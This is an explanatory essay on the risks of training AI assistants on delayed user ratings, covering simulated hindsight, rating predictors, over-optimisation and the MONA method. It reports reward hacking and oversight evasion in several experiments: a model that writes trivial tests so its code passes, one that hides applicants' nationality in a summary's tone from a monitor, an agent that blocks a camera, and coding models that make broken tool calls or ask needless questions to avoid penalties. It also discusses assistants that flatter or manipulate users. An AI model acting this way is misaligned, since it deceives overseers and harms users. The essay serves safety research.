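Delaying the rating could make this worse. Right after the conversation, the user may feel uneasy about taking the credit and rate the answer lower. A month later, the trick has worked and the unease has faded. By then, the user knows more about what the advice achieved for them, and an assistant trained on these later ratings would learn to give advice that works for the person who rates it. But the colleague might discover the lie within the month and confront the user, who would then have a reason to rate the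 answer low. Harm to others affects the rating mainly when it leads to consequences for the user.

Some harms are spread so thinly across other people that they never affect the user's later rating. An assistant could help a user send applications to 200 employers, most of them a poor match. If each application takes a recruiter five minutes, the recruiters lose almost 17 hours in total, but none of them has much reason to complain, and the user gets a few more interviews.

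Some real conversations harm people who have no chance to rate them. Most of the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study who acted on false beliefs expressed no regret, but a partner one of them left might have rated the same advice very differently. Nobody appears to have measured how often an assistant's advice harms someone other than the user, so it is hard to say how much harm the ratings miss.

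### Users who don't answer

Suppose a company sends the thirty-day question to 1,000 users. The assistant served 800 of them well, and half of those answer. It harmed the other 200, and only a tenth of them answer, perhaps because the rest have stopped using the app.

| | Users | Share who answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well served | 800 | 50% | 400, all approving |
| Harmed | 200 | 10% | 20, all disapproving |

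The company sees 400 approvals among 420 answers, which is 95%, although the assistant served only 80% of its users well. In general, if a share $q$ of users are well served, and the response rates are $a$ for them and $b$ for those who are harmed, then

$$\text{measured approval} = \frac{qa}{qa + (1 - q)\,b}$$

Measured approval is right only if $a$ and $b$ are equal. It can also be too low, because angry people sometimes have more reason to answer than contented ones. If the two response rates in the example were swapped, measured approval would be 44%. The size and direction of the error for assistants are unknown.

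If the response rates never changed, the bias would do limited damage to comparisons between assistants, because a better assistant would still get a higher figure, though by a smaller margin. Raising the share of users served well from 80% to 90% would raise measured approval only from 95.2% to 97.8%, making the improvement harder to detect.

A company could also score each conversation separately, with +1 for approval, −1 for disapproval and 0 for silence. Advice that serves a share $q$ of users well then earns an average of

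$$0.5q - 0.1(1 - q)$$

This is above zero whenever $q$ is more than one-sixth, so advice that harmed four users in five would score higher than a cautious answer that nobody rated. If everyone replied, advice would have to serve more than half its users well to score above zero.

The damage is greater when the assistant can affect who answers. Suppose it still harms 200 users, but only 5% of them reply instead of 10%. Measured approval rises to 97.6%, almost as much as if the assistant had harmed only 100 users.

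There is some evidence of a similar effect in hospitals. Qiu and colleagues describe reports that surgeons in New York denied treatment to high-risk patients after the state published individual surgeons' death rates. If a surgeon turns a patient away and the patient dies, the death doesn't count in that surgeon's rate. Qiu and colleagues also cite a sharp rise between 2006 and 2013 in the share of deaths that British hospitals recorded under palliative care, which changed the number of expected deaths in the statistics. Both practices would have improved the figures without improving anyone's treatment.

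An assistant can make unhappy users less likely to answer a later survey. A user who complains about the new job in the second week is likely to give a low score in the fourth. If the assistant's replies to complaints happened to be long and dull, more of these users would stop using it before the survey, and the average score would rise. Whether training would reinforce this habit depends on how the company treats unanswered surveys. If it updates the policy only on conversations that received an answer, the dull replies that drove people away would mostly be neither rewarded nor penalized. But if it compares versions of the assistant by their average scores and keeps the best, as companies do in A/B tests, the version that lost its unhappy users could win.

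## When a model stands in for the later rater

A company that gets too few answers to its thirty-day question, or gets them too late, can have a model supply the missing scores. The model can simulate how the user's decision turns out, or predict the later rating from early signs. The company then trains the assistant on the model's output, and the assistant can earn high scores from the model's mistakes without changing what users would say a month later.

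### Why real delayed ratings are awkward to train on

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says it can collect users' reactions, retrain its coding model and release the new version in about five hours. At that pace, a company could finish 144 rounds of training before the first thirty-day survey scores for a version came in, and those scores would describe a model that nobody was still using. Cursor says that training on data from a different version of the model would make the process harder and raise the risk of over-optimising.

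Ratings are also scarce, even when giving one takes a single tap. Han and colleagues trained Meta's heart predictor on 100,000 messages that had received a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so collecting that many takes about 100 million messages. A survey a month later takes more effort than a tap, and the people who answer it may not be typical.

Much of what affects a thirty-day score also has nothing to do with any particular answer. Suppose the user has had thirty conversations with the assistant by then, and half of the variation in scores comes from things outside those conversations, such as the manager or the user's health. If the conversations account equally for the other half, the one about the job offer accounts for a sixtieth of the variation. Han and colleagues warn that signals with little connection to particular responses can be much harder to model.

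### Simulating the outcome

Liang and colleagues built the best-tested simulation of a later rating. The table shows how a score reaches the policy in their simulated shop and what could go wrong at each step.

| Step | Input | Output | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers | The customer's question and the product table | Advice | |
| A simulated customer decides | The advice | A purchase, or none | The simulated customer is easier or harder to fool than real people |
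| The world model generates an outcome | The decision and the facts, without the conversation | For example, "the television lacks 8K" | Predictions are too favourable for some decisions |
| An evaluator compares two shops | Both conversations and their outcomes | A preference | A pleasant conversation makes up for a poor outcome |
| A reward model learns the preferences | A prompt and a response | A number | The number is too high for some kinds of answer |
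| The policy trains | The numbers | An updated policy | The policy learns whatever the earlier steps overvalue |

The simulated customer seems to have been realistic. In a separate check, 30 people worked through each of ten training scenarios. The language model playing the customer picked the same shop as most people in all ten, and its buying decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios can't show how realistic the simulated customer would remain once training had changed the assistant's answers.

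The argument for simulation depends on keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt. Write $x$ for the facts, $y$ for what the assistant says, $d$ for the user's decision and $o$ for the outcome. A world model $P_W$ that is blind to the conversation satisfies

$$P_W(o \mid d, x, y) = P_W(o \mid d, x)$$

So for any given decision, nothing the assistant says can change the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant has "no incentive to distort" the world model's predictions, even if they contain errors.

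They tested how much accuracy matters by replacing the large world model, Llama-3.1-70B, with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, which simulated outcomes less accurately. These are the results with PPO, on scales from −1 to 1:

| Training signal | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
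| Hindsight from the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Training with the small world model improved utility 93% as much as training with the large one, and given the margins of error (±0.041 and ±0.025), the two may not differ at all. The assistant trained with the small model got a higher rating and slightly lower utility, as one would expect if it had learned to exploit a weaker simulator, but the differences are too small to establish that.

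### What a blind simulator can still reward

The argument shows that the assistant can't get a more favorable prediction by persuading the simulator, but it can still persuade the user to make decisions for which the prediction is already too favorable. Suppose the user has two job offers, and the world model overestimates how well start-ups do because its training text had more stories about successful start-ups than failed ones. The numbers are invented.

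| Decision | Real average worth | Simulated average worth |
|---|---|---|
| Join the established company | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Join the start-up | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

Training on the simulated outcomes would favour advice that leads users to the start-up, even though the world model never receives that advice.

Some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so the highest-scoring one is still the best. In the job example, the error would be harmless only if it applied to staying as well. If the simulator overrated both jobs by 0.4 but rated staying correctly, the start-up would seem to be worth 0.3, and for a user with no other offer, accepting it would score higher in the simulation than staying.

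The more decisions an assistant can steer people towards, the larger the simulator error it is likely to find. If the decisions are equally good and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring of four decisions is overrated by about one standard deviation on average, and the highest-scoring of 100 by about two and a half. Customers in the shop had only four choices, including buying nothing, and the world model mainly had to work out whether the product had one feature. The simplicity of the shop may therefore explain much of the good result with a small world model. Liang and colleagues say that a simple query may not be enough to simulate long, complicated consequences.

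Two other models in the process do receive the assistant's words. The evaluator compares full conversations as well as outcomes, so a warmer conversation could win when the outcomes are equally good. With PPO, the reward model then scores a response using only the prompt and the response itself. It has to predict from that text what an evaluator with hindsight would have preferred, so a well-phrased answer could exploit it. There is no clear sign of this in the shop, where hindsight training led to the same utility with PPO as with DPO, which uses no separate reward model.

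A blind simulator also misses consequences that depend on how the conversation changed the user. Suppose two users accept the same job, but one assistant taught its user to ask the new manager for regular feedback, while the other left its user suspicious of colleagues. A world model that receives only the decision and the facts about the job will generate the same kind of month for both, so the resulting rating won't reward the useful lesson or penalize the suspicion.

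The theory by Liang and colleagues does allow for such effects, because the user's state of mind $z$ keeps influencing what the user does after the conversation. But simulating those later actions requires information about $z$, and $z$ partly depends on what the assistant said. A developer therefore has to choose between a simulator that ignores these effects and one that the assistant's words can influence. This hardly matters for a television, because the screen's resolution doesn't depend on the buyer's mood.

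A simulated rater that keeps the user's original preferences also has the advantage that its score won't rise if the user grows fond of the assistant or starts to expect less from a job. In this respect, simulated hindsight may be safer than asking real users, provided the rater's preferences do stay fixed.

### Predicting the rating from early signs

The other approach keeps real users but doesn't wait for their final opinion:

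1. The company records conversations along with early signs, such as thanks, complaints, heart emojis or a return visit the next day.
2. For the users who later answer the thirty-day question, it trains a model to predict the answer from the conversation and the early signs.
3. The predictor then scores every conversation, including those of users who never answered.
4. The policy trains on the predicted scores.

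At best, such a predictor would provide some of the benefit of hindsight on the first day. If confident claims about an employer's finances tend to precede low scores a month later, the predictor could learn to mark them down immediately. It could also learn from scores that don't come in matched pairs. Han and colleagues used a public dataset to test whether a model could learn to rank responses from separate approvals and disapprovals, and its accuracy was only 3% lower than with direct comparisons.

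The predictor learns from conversations with an earlier policy. Suppose that in those conversations, users who thanked the assistant warmly on the first day tended to give it a 4 later, because good advice led to both. A new policy trained on the predictor can then score well by complimenting users to get them to thank it. This again rewards flattery in the original conversation, which the thirty-day wait was supposed to discourage.

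Meta's system skipped the second step because Han and colleagues had no later opinions to train on. Instead, they predicted hearts and relied on the association between hearts and whether users were still active in the second week. Three links have to hold for this to work, and the evidence differs for each.

Predicted hearts were strongly linked to actual hearts. Given one message that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the predictor scored the first higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that the team had not trained on hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real hearts. The link also held up fairly well under training. The average score rose by 18% at the middle weight and 33% at the highest, while real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, and both gaps are within the margins of error.

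The link from hearts to retention is much weaker. People who like a chatbot probably both send hearts and come back, so the association doesn't show that training for more hearts makes anyone return. Even if it did, the effect would be tiny. A ten-point rise in the share of hearts went with 8% higher odds of retention, but the most heavily trained version raised hearts only from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. If the two shares measure the same thing, the odds of retention would rise by about 0.02%. The team gives A/B results for hearts but not for retention.

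The policy didn't need to fool the heart predictor to game its reward, because real users did send more hearts, with the biggest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But more hearts didn't mean better answers, since the chatbot also said needless goodbyes and scored lower on helpfulness. In one example, a user had just said hello, and the predictor scored a reply that said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day above one that asked how they were. The predictor also sometimes marked down justified refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal, and filtering the training data barely helped.

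### Reading satisfaction from behaviour

Other researchers have tried to infer satisfaction from what users do next. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. They collected 6,589 searches in which users rated the overview from 1 to 5. Their model receives the question, the overview and a record of the user's behaviour, such as which pages they opened and for how long. It labels each action as a sign of satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, then predicts the rating.

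On searches the team held back for testing, the predictions correlated at 0.46 with the real ratings. This was better than every other method they tried, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Behaviour is hard to interpret because the same action can mean opposite things. A user who spends more than 30 seconds on a web page after reading the overview may be looking for something it left out or following up an interest it sparked.

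Wang and colleagues did not train an assistant on these predictions. If a company did, and the predictor treated opening other pages as a bad sign, an overview could score better by sounding so complete that users didn't check it. The users' own ratings might not correct this. In the same data, automated measures of whether an overview was faithful to its sources correlated at less than 0.1 with satisfaction, though poor measures may partly explain the low correlations.

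Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained on inferred satisfaction, using very small models and simulated users. An agent shopped in a simulated online store by day, and each night it trained on the attempts that a separate model had accepted. That model was given the customer's request and reaction but nothing about what the agent had done, and training never changed it. The agent could therefore influence it only through the customer.

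An early version of the reaction-reading model could misread politeness as success. It gave its top score to the reaction of a customer who warmly thanked the agent for trying and left, although the agent had bought nothing. Three of five agents trained on one or more such failures on the first night. Their scores on a test out of 100 fell to between 0 and 3, while agents trained on the true outcome reached 62. Kongsilp then built a version that first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%. For two weeks, four of five agents then did nearly as well as those trained on true outcomes. But they had only about two accepted attempts a day to learn from, and by day 60 their scores had dropped to between 9 and 22. The cause of this decline is unclear.

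A customer-service test is closer to the problem of delayed ratings. The simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking. They often thanked it sincerely after a failure, and 80% of the accepted conversations were failures. The model that read their reactions interpreted the thanks correctly, but the customers were wrong about what had happened. The larger agent's success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, so some of the fall has another cause. There were only three runs of each kind.

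A rating given after the airline had charged for an uncancelled flight would reflect the failure, but a prediction based on the user's thanks on the first day would not. An early reaction reflects only what the user knew at the time, so a predictor that relies on it loses much of the information that made the later rating useful.

Cursor, a commercial product, bases its model's rewards on signs from real users, such as whether the model's code stays in the project and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor reports that in an A/B test, edits survived 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, Cursor also found that models had learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Putting off an edit also avoids negative rewards, because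 an edit that the model never makes can't fail.

### How far to train against a predictor

Training too hard against a reward model can backfire, a problem called over-optimisation. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues used one reward model in place of human judgment and trained others to imitate it. As they optimised responses against an imitation, the original model's score rose, then levelled off or fell. True quality doesn't always follow that curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes later work in which it could also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on which behaviours the reward model's errors favoured.

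Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of human feedback. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons that the reward model learned from, and $K$ the distance that training may move the policy from its starting point, which researchers measure with a quantity called KL divergence. Let $\sigma$ be the spread in the true quality of responses and $p$ the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. In their simplified model, the improvement in true quality can't exceed

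$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The formula resembles picking the best of many random draws, where each extra draw helps less than the one before. The smaller of the permitted distance and the logarithm of the amount of data sets the limit. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

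A company with few delayed ratings can still get much of the benefit, because going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable improvement by only about 41%. But it has to stop training earlier. Aouad and colleagues recommend that $K$ grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, so $K$ should be about half as large with a thousand comparisons as with a million. Training beyond that point risks exploiting the predictor's errors.

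The law assumes that the labels reflect the true standard, apart from random noise. Thirty-day scores may also be systematically too high, for instance because users have grown attached to the assistant or never found out about a failure. More ratings would only make the predictor better at reproducing those errors, and training could then exploit them even while the predictions matched users' actual ratings.

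A company can also collect new ratings and retrain the predictor as the policy changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that this slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round. With thirty-day scores, even the newest ratings are for a policy at least a month old, so training can push the policy towards the predictor's mistakes for a month before any user's later rating can expose them.

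## Remedies and what each leaves open

A company can prevent some of this gaming by asking its thirty-day question more carefully. Careful asking can't prevent the rest, because it depends on which version of the user the company listens to or on how training uses the answer.

### Better measurement

One safeguard against changing standards is to have users write down their goals before the assistant says anything. In the job-offer example, the user might write that pay matters most, then hours, then colleagues. A month later, the company shows the user this list and asks for a rating of the job on each item. A poorly paid job should still score low on pay, even if the assistant has spent thirty evenings moving the conversation from pay to the friendly office. The company could also ask users, before and after the assistant's answer, how likely they think the job is to work out. If users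 come away expecting 51% of such moves to succeed and 60% do, the assistant may be lowering expectations.

Scoring people by their earlier goals is close to the initial reward that Carroll and colleagues describe, and it can cause what they call lock-in. Their example is a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences its user had at the start. If the user endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if the user would later question them. Similarly, if the user in the new job learns that colleagues matter more than pay, a score based on their earlier goals would not reflect this. The company could ask for two scores, one by the old list and one by the user's present standards. A gap between them would show that something had changed, but not whether the assistant caused the change or whether it was for the better.

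To limit the assistant's influence on the user's memory, the survey can show the original conversation alongside facts that someone has checked, such as the payslip, the hours worked and a log of the assistant's searches. The log would show that the search of the employer's finances found nothing usable. Collecting such facts takes staff, and many users won't want to hand over a payslip. Rereading a persuasive conversation may also persuade the user again, so the survey should probably show the facts first.

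Asking at random dates makes it harder to postpone harm until after the survey. Suppose the company draws the date $N$ separately for each user, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ for day $t$, and asks how things are going that day. If the answers equal $r_t$, the user's welfare on day $t$, their average is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_N] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = (1-\gamma)\,U$$

This is proportional to the user's discounted utility over the whole future. The assistant can't save its warmest conversation for the evening before the survey, and no repayment holiday on a loan is certain to last until after the survey. But with $\gamma = 0.999$, half the surveys would go out more than about 690 days later, and one in ten more than six years later. Asking about single days also brings the measure closer to real-time reward, which can still favour converting someone like Bob.

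The company can follow up with a random sample of the users who don't answer. In the earlier example, 580 of 1,000 users never answered, and measured approval was 95% when the true figure was 80%. If the company used phone calls and payments to get replies from a random 100 of those 580, about 69 would approve and 31 would disapprove. Scaling those answers up to 580 and adding the original 420 gives the correct 80%. A real follow-up won't reach everyone, but even if only 60% of the well-served users and 40% of the harmed users in the sample replied, the estimate would be about 85%.

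A survey of people who took one job can't show how the other would have gone. To estimate that, the company needs to give similar users different advice at random. For example, the assistant could recommend ambitious offer A to half of the users choosing between it and routine offer B, and recommend B to the other half. The company would then have to compare what the jobs were worth, since approval would still favour B. With the numbers used earlier, about 35 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting A's advantage if everyone followed the advice. If the recommendation changed only one decision in six, the company would need about 1,400 in each group for the same chance.

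Giving people advice that the company believes is worse is hard to justify when the stakes are high. It is easier to justify comparing the different answers that a language model can already give to the same question. A group that receives no advice is also useful. Without a control group, the trial by Luettgau and colleagues could not have shown that the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being.

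Finally, the company can add measures that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as the user's pay after a year or how well the user works without the assistant. These measures are also incomplete. Pay is a poor indicator of whether the user is happy, and an assistant trained to raise it would recommend the best-paid job to someone who wanted shorter hours.

| Route in the job-offer example | What would expose it | What could still hide it |
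|---|---|---|
| The assistant recommends B because it rarely disappoints | Random advice, with the worth of both jobs measured | Benefits that nobody measures |
| It talks users out of good moves | Following up users who declined, and comparing them with users advised to accept | Too few users with a similar choice |
| It retells the bad second week as a good one | Notes the user made at the time | Events that nobody wrote down |
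| It shifts the user's priorities from pay to colleagues | Goals recorded before the advice | Honest learning, which looks the same |
| It makes the user dependent | A randomly assigned break from the assistant, with work compared before and after | Skills that fade more slowly than the test can detect |
| It recommends a loan with late repayments | Later, random survey dates and repayment records | Harm after the last survey |
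| It leaves the old team short of staff | Asking the old team | Harm to people the company can't identify |
| It exploits a simulator that overrates start-ups | Comparing simulated outcomes with the real ones of recent users | Changes in the policy since those users' conversations |

None of the experiments discussed so far trained an assistant on ratings collected with all these safeguards. The case for the safeguards comes mainly from arithmetic and ordinary practice in surveys and trials.

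### Choosing whose judgment counts

When a person has changed, even perfect measurements wouldn't settle which version of them should judge the result. Several of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare are meant to address influence directly.

**Natural shifts reward** judges events by the preferences the person would have had without the assistant. If $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, the objective is

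$$U_{\text{natural}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\;R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

In the job-offer example, a company could estimate these preferences by asking people who started a similar job with similar goals but had no assistant. The assistant would gain nothing by changing the user's standards, because its score wouldn't depend on the changed ones. But it would also get no credit for helping the user reach wiser standards than they would have reached alone.

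**Constrained real-time reward** adds up the user's reactions as they happen, but allows only policies under which the user's mind develops exactly as it would have without the assistant.

**ParetoUD** allows influence if every version of the person agrees to it. A policy $\pi$ has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

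so that no state of mind the person could reach would rate the policy as worse than inaction. Among the policies that pass, the objective picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

The table shows which actions are best under these objectives in four of the paper's examples over several steps, with each person starting in their original state of mind. It includes myopic reward, which counts only the next step.

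| Example | Natural shifts | Constrained real-time | ParetoUD | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and conspiracy content | Don't show it | Don't show it | Don't show it | Don't show it |
| Derek, who would hate being a poet | Push him into it | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Push him into it |
| News or clickbait | Clickbait | News | News | Clickbait |
| Diana, who would be glad of a nudge | Leave her alone | Leave her alone | Leave her alone | Leave her alone |

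Natural shifts reward judges outcomes by the preferences the user would have had without the system's influence. It gives the wrong result for Derek because he would have stayed ambitious, and the ambitious Derek approves of poetry however miserable it makes him. It also favors serving clickbait, because the user would never have become disillusioned without it, so the disillusioned user's low ratings don't count.

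Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid both mistakes, but the only policy they allow for Bob, Derek and Diana is to do nothing, which leaves Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They add that if no action passes the ParetoUD test, it may be worth asking whether to build the system at all.

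ParetoUD would still allow some help with the job offer, such as negotiating higher pay without giving anything up, which should suit both the version of the user who cares about money and the one who cares about colleagues. But versions of the user with false beliefs also get a veto, because the model counts beliefs as part of the state of mind. If the assistant could convince the user that the new manager was plotting against them, that suspicious version could object to advice to trust the manager. An assistant that can produce more states of mind therefore has to satisfy more versions of the user.

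These objectives are also far from usable as training methods. They require knowing what the user would be like without the assistant, and ParetoUD requires knowing how every reachable version of the user would rate every outcome. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn this from many different people, assuming that people in the same state of mind judge alike. They are cautiously optimistic because people usually help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

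The company could instead treat one version of the user, such as a calm and well-informed one, as authoritative. Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward and point out that someone still has to choose the version.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

A different approach accepts that the rater may be open to influence and limits how far training can reward an assistant for exploiting that over time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_t$ that leads to the highest total of present and future rewards. MONA counts only the reward for the action itself, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later:

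$$\text{ordinary: } \max_{a_t}\; r_t + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max_{a_t}\; r^{I}_t + r^{A}_t$$

Here $r_t$ now means the reward given in training at step $t$, $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's approval.

Suppose the user complains about the new job on day 12. If a company trains on the thirty-day score, replies that play the problem down become more common when they tend to raise that score. Under MONA, an overseer judges the reply on day 12 by how much it seems likely to help the user, and the score on day 30 never affects that judgment.

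MONA addresses multi-step reward hacking, where an undesired strategy earns a high total reward through at least two steps, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Building attachment over thirty evenings could qualify, as could gradually retelling the month. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal model to show that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while MONA limits that incentive to the current step.

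In one MONA experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write one trivial test ten times, then code that did almost nothing. When it had to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order and returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the reward for passing the tests no longer affected how the model wrote them. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on hidden tests.

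This is a useful parallel to delayed ratings because the model first shaped the standard and then benefited from it. But the setting is somewhat artificial, since the researchers had also told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Without using nationality, the model could earn an average reward of at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1.

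Ordinary training pushed the reward above that level. The model had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, which the monitor rarely caught. The MONA model stayed near 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's released data for agents trained with a neural network. With ordinary training, the agent exploited the camera 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

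These experiments are good evidence that limiting how far rewards reach back can prevent multi-step hacking. But none of them involved a person whose beliefs or preferences changed, so we can only infer that MONA would also prevent a month of subtle influence on a user.

### What the overseer has to foresee

Under MONA, the overseer has to judge the advice about the job before anyone knows how the job will go, so the approval lacks the information that hindsight ratings were meant to provide. If the overseer is too optimistic about the job, training can reward the same exaggeration that an immediate rating would. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy, because a flattering answer is a single-step hack.

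The overseer may still be a better forecaster than the user, who might be hoping for a yes. In an accompanying post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah suggest that approval could draw on forecasting exercises or thousands of hours of research. Unlike a later rater, an overseer can compare offers A and B before the user chooses, and mark the assistant down for omitting a contract clause that won't matter for three years. MONA could therefore help with self-confirming advice and late harms too, if the overseer thinks of them.

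How well the method works depends on the quality of this forecast. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval matches the future value of the best possible policy, MONA finds an equally good policy. If approval reflects the future value of a merely competent adviser's policy, MONA does at least as well as that adviser. But MONA may miss a good plan that no overseer would recognise in advance. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant.

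A company might try to keep both advantages by letting the overseer see a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tested something similar in the loan experiment. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from the summary and used its reward as approval, in place of the overseer's judgment. The trained model learned to influence the frozen one through the tone of the summary, and the hacking returned.

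They present this as a warning about the simulated hindsight that Liang and colleagues propose. The warning is fair, but it applies mainly when the outcome measure is wrong. The loan data rewarded decisions based on nationality, whereas the simulated shop correctly penalised customers' bad purchases, and hindsight helped there. A thirty-day score probably falls between the two, since it reflects real results but also attachment and missing information.

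For the same reason, asking experts to forecast the thirty-day score would not be a safe form of approval. A good forecaster would know that a warm assistant may get a higher score, and so would approve of warmth even if it did nothing for the user. The overseer has to forecast how well the user will do instead.

Expert approval is also expensive, so a company would probably train a model to imitate it. Heath tried this on the camera task with two models, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best version showed no hacking but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and most other attempts failed at the task. Heath trained the best version for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the poor result to too little training. An agent that seldom completes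 the task has little chance to exploit it, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

Farquhar and colleagues also warn that an agent could find a multi-step hack by accident if each step happened to look good to the overseer. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because it would probably reduce performance, and recommended improving monitoring first.

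### Using delayed ratings only as an audit

A company could train its assistant on other signals and use delayed ratings only to check the result. Training would then not reward the assistant for raising the thirty-day score, so errors in the score would be less likely to correlate with the assistant's habits. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah similarly suggest that a good evaluation kept out of training may reveal when the training reward is misleading.

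An audit also needs far fewer ratings than training does. In the human shopping study by Liang and colleagues, the two assistants' hindsight ratings differed by 1.06 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 32 independent ratings of each assistant would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. A company could interview that many users properly, check their documents and follow up with those who didn't reply. It could hardly do the same for the hundreds of thousands of conversations it might want for training.

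Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria, because the behaviour that survives is what the monitor misses. Their loan experiment is less direct evidence for this than it seems, because in one run they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone of the summary. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality. So keeping a check out of training removes one cause of evasion, but doesn't guarantee that the check will catch everything.

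A company that uses audit results to choose between versions is still selecting for high ratings to some extent. Choosing the highest-rated of ten versions passes at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information from the ratings into the product, far less than training on every score could. But if the ten are equally good, the chosen version will on average look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. Having new users rate it corrects this. Repeated selection would still gradually favour versions that make people attached or drive away dissatisfied users, unless the audit also measures those effects.

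The main loss is that the assistant no longer learns directly from how things turned out. In the simulated shop, an audit would have shown that the assistant trained on immediate ratings was harmful, but the developers would have had to find the cause and work out a fix themselves. That might be easy when an assistant invents product features and much harder when it gives slightly worse career advice to a small group of users.

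The company also has to act on what it finds. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. A delayed audit makes such decisions harder. Waiting thirty days for the ratings before releasing a version widely also delays any improvements, but if the company doesn't wait, many people will already have acted on bad advice by the time the ratings arrive.
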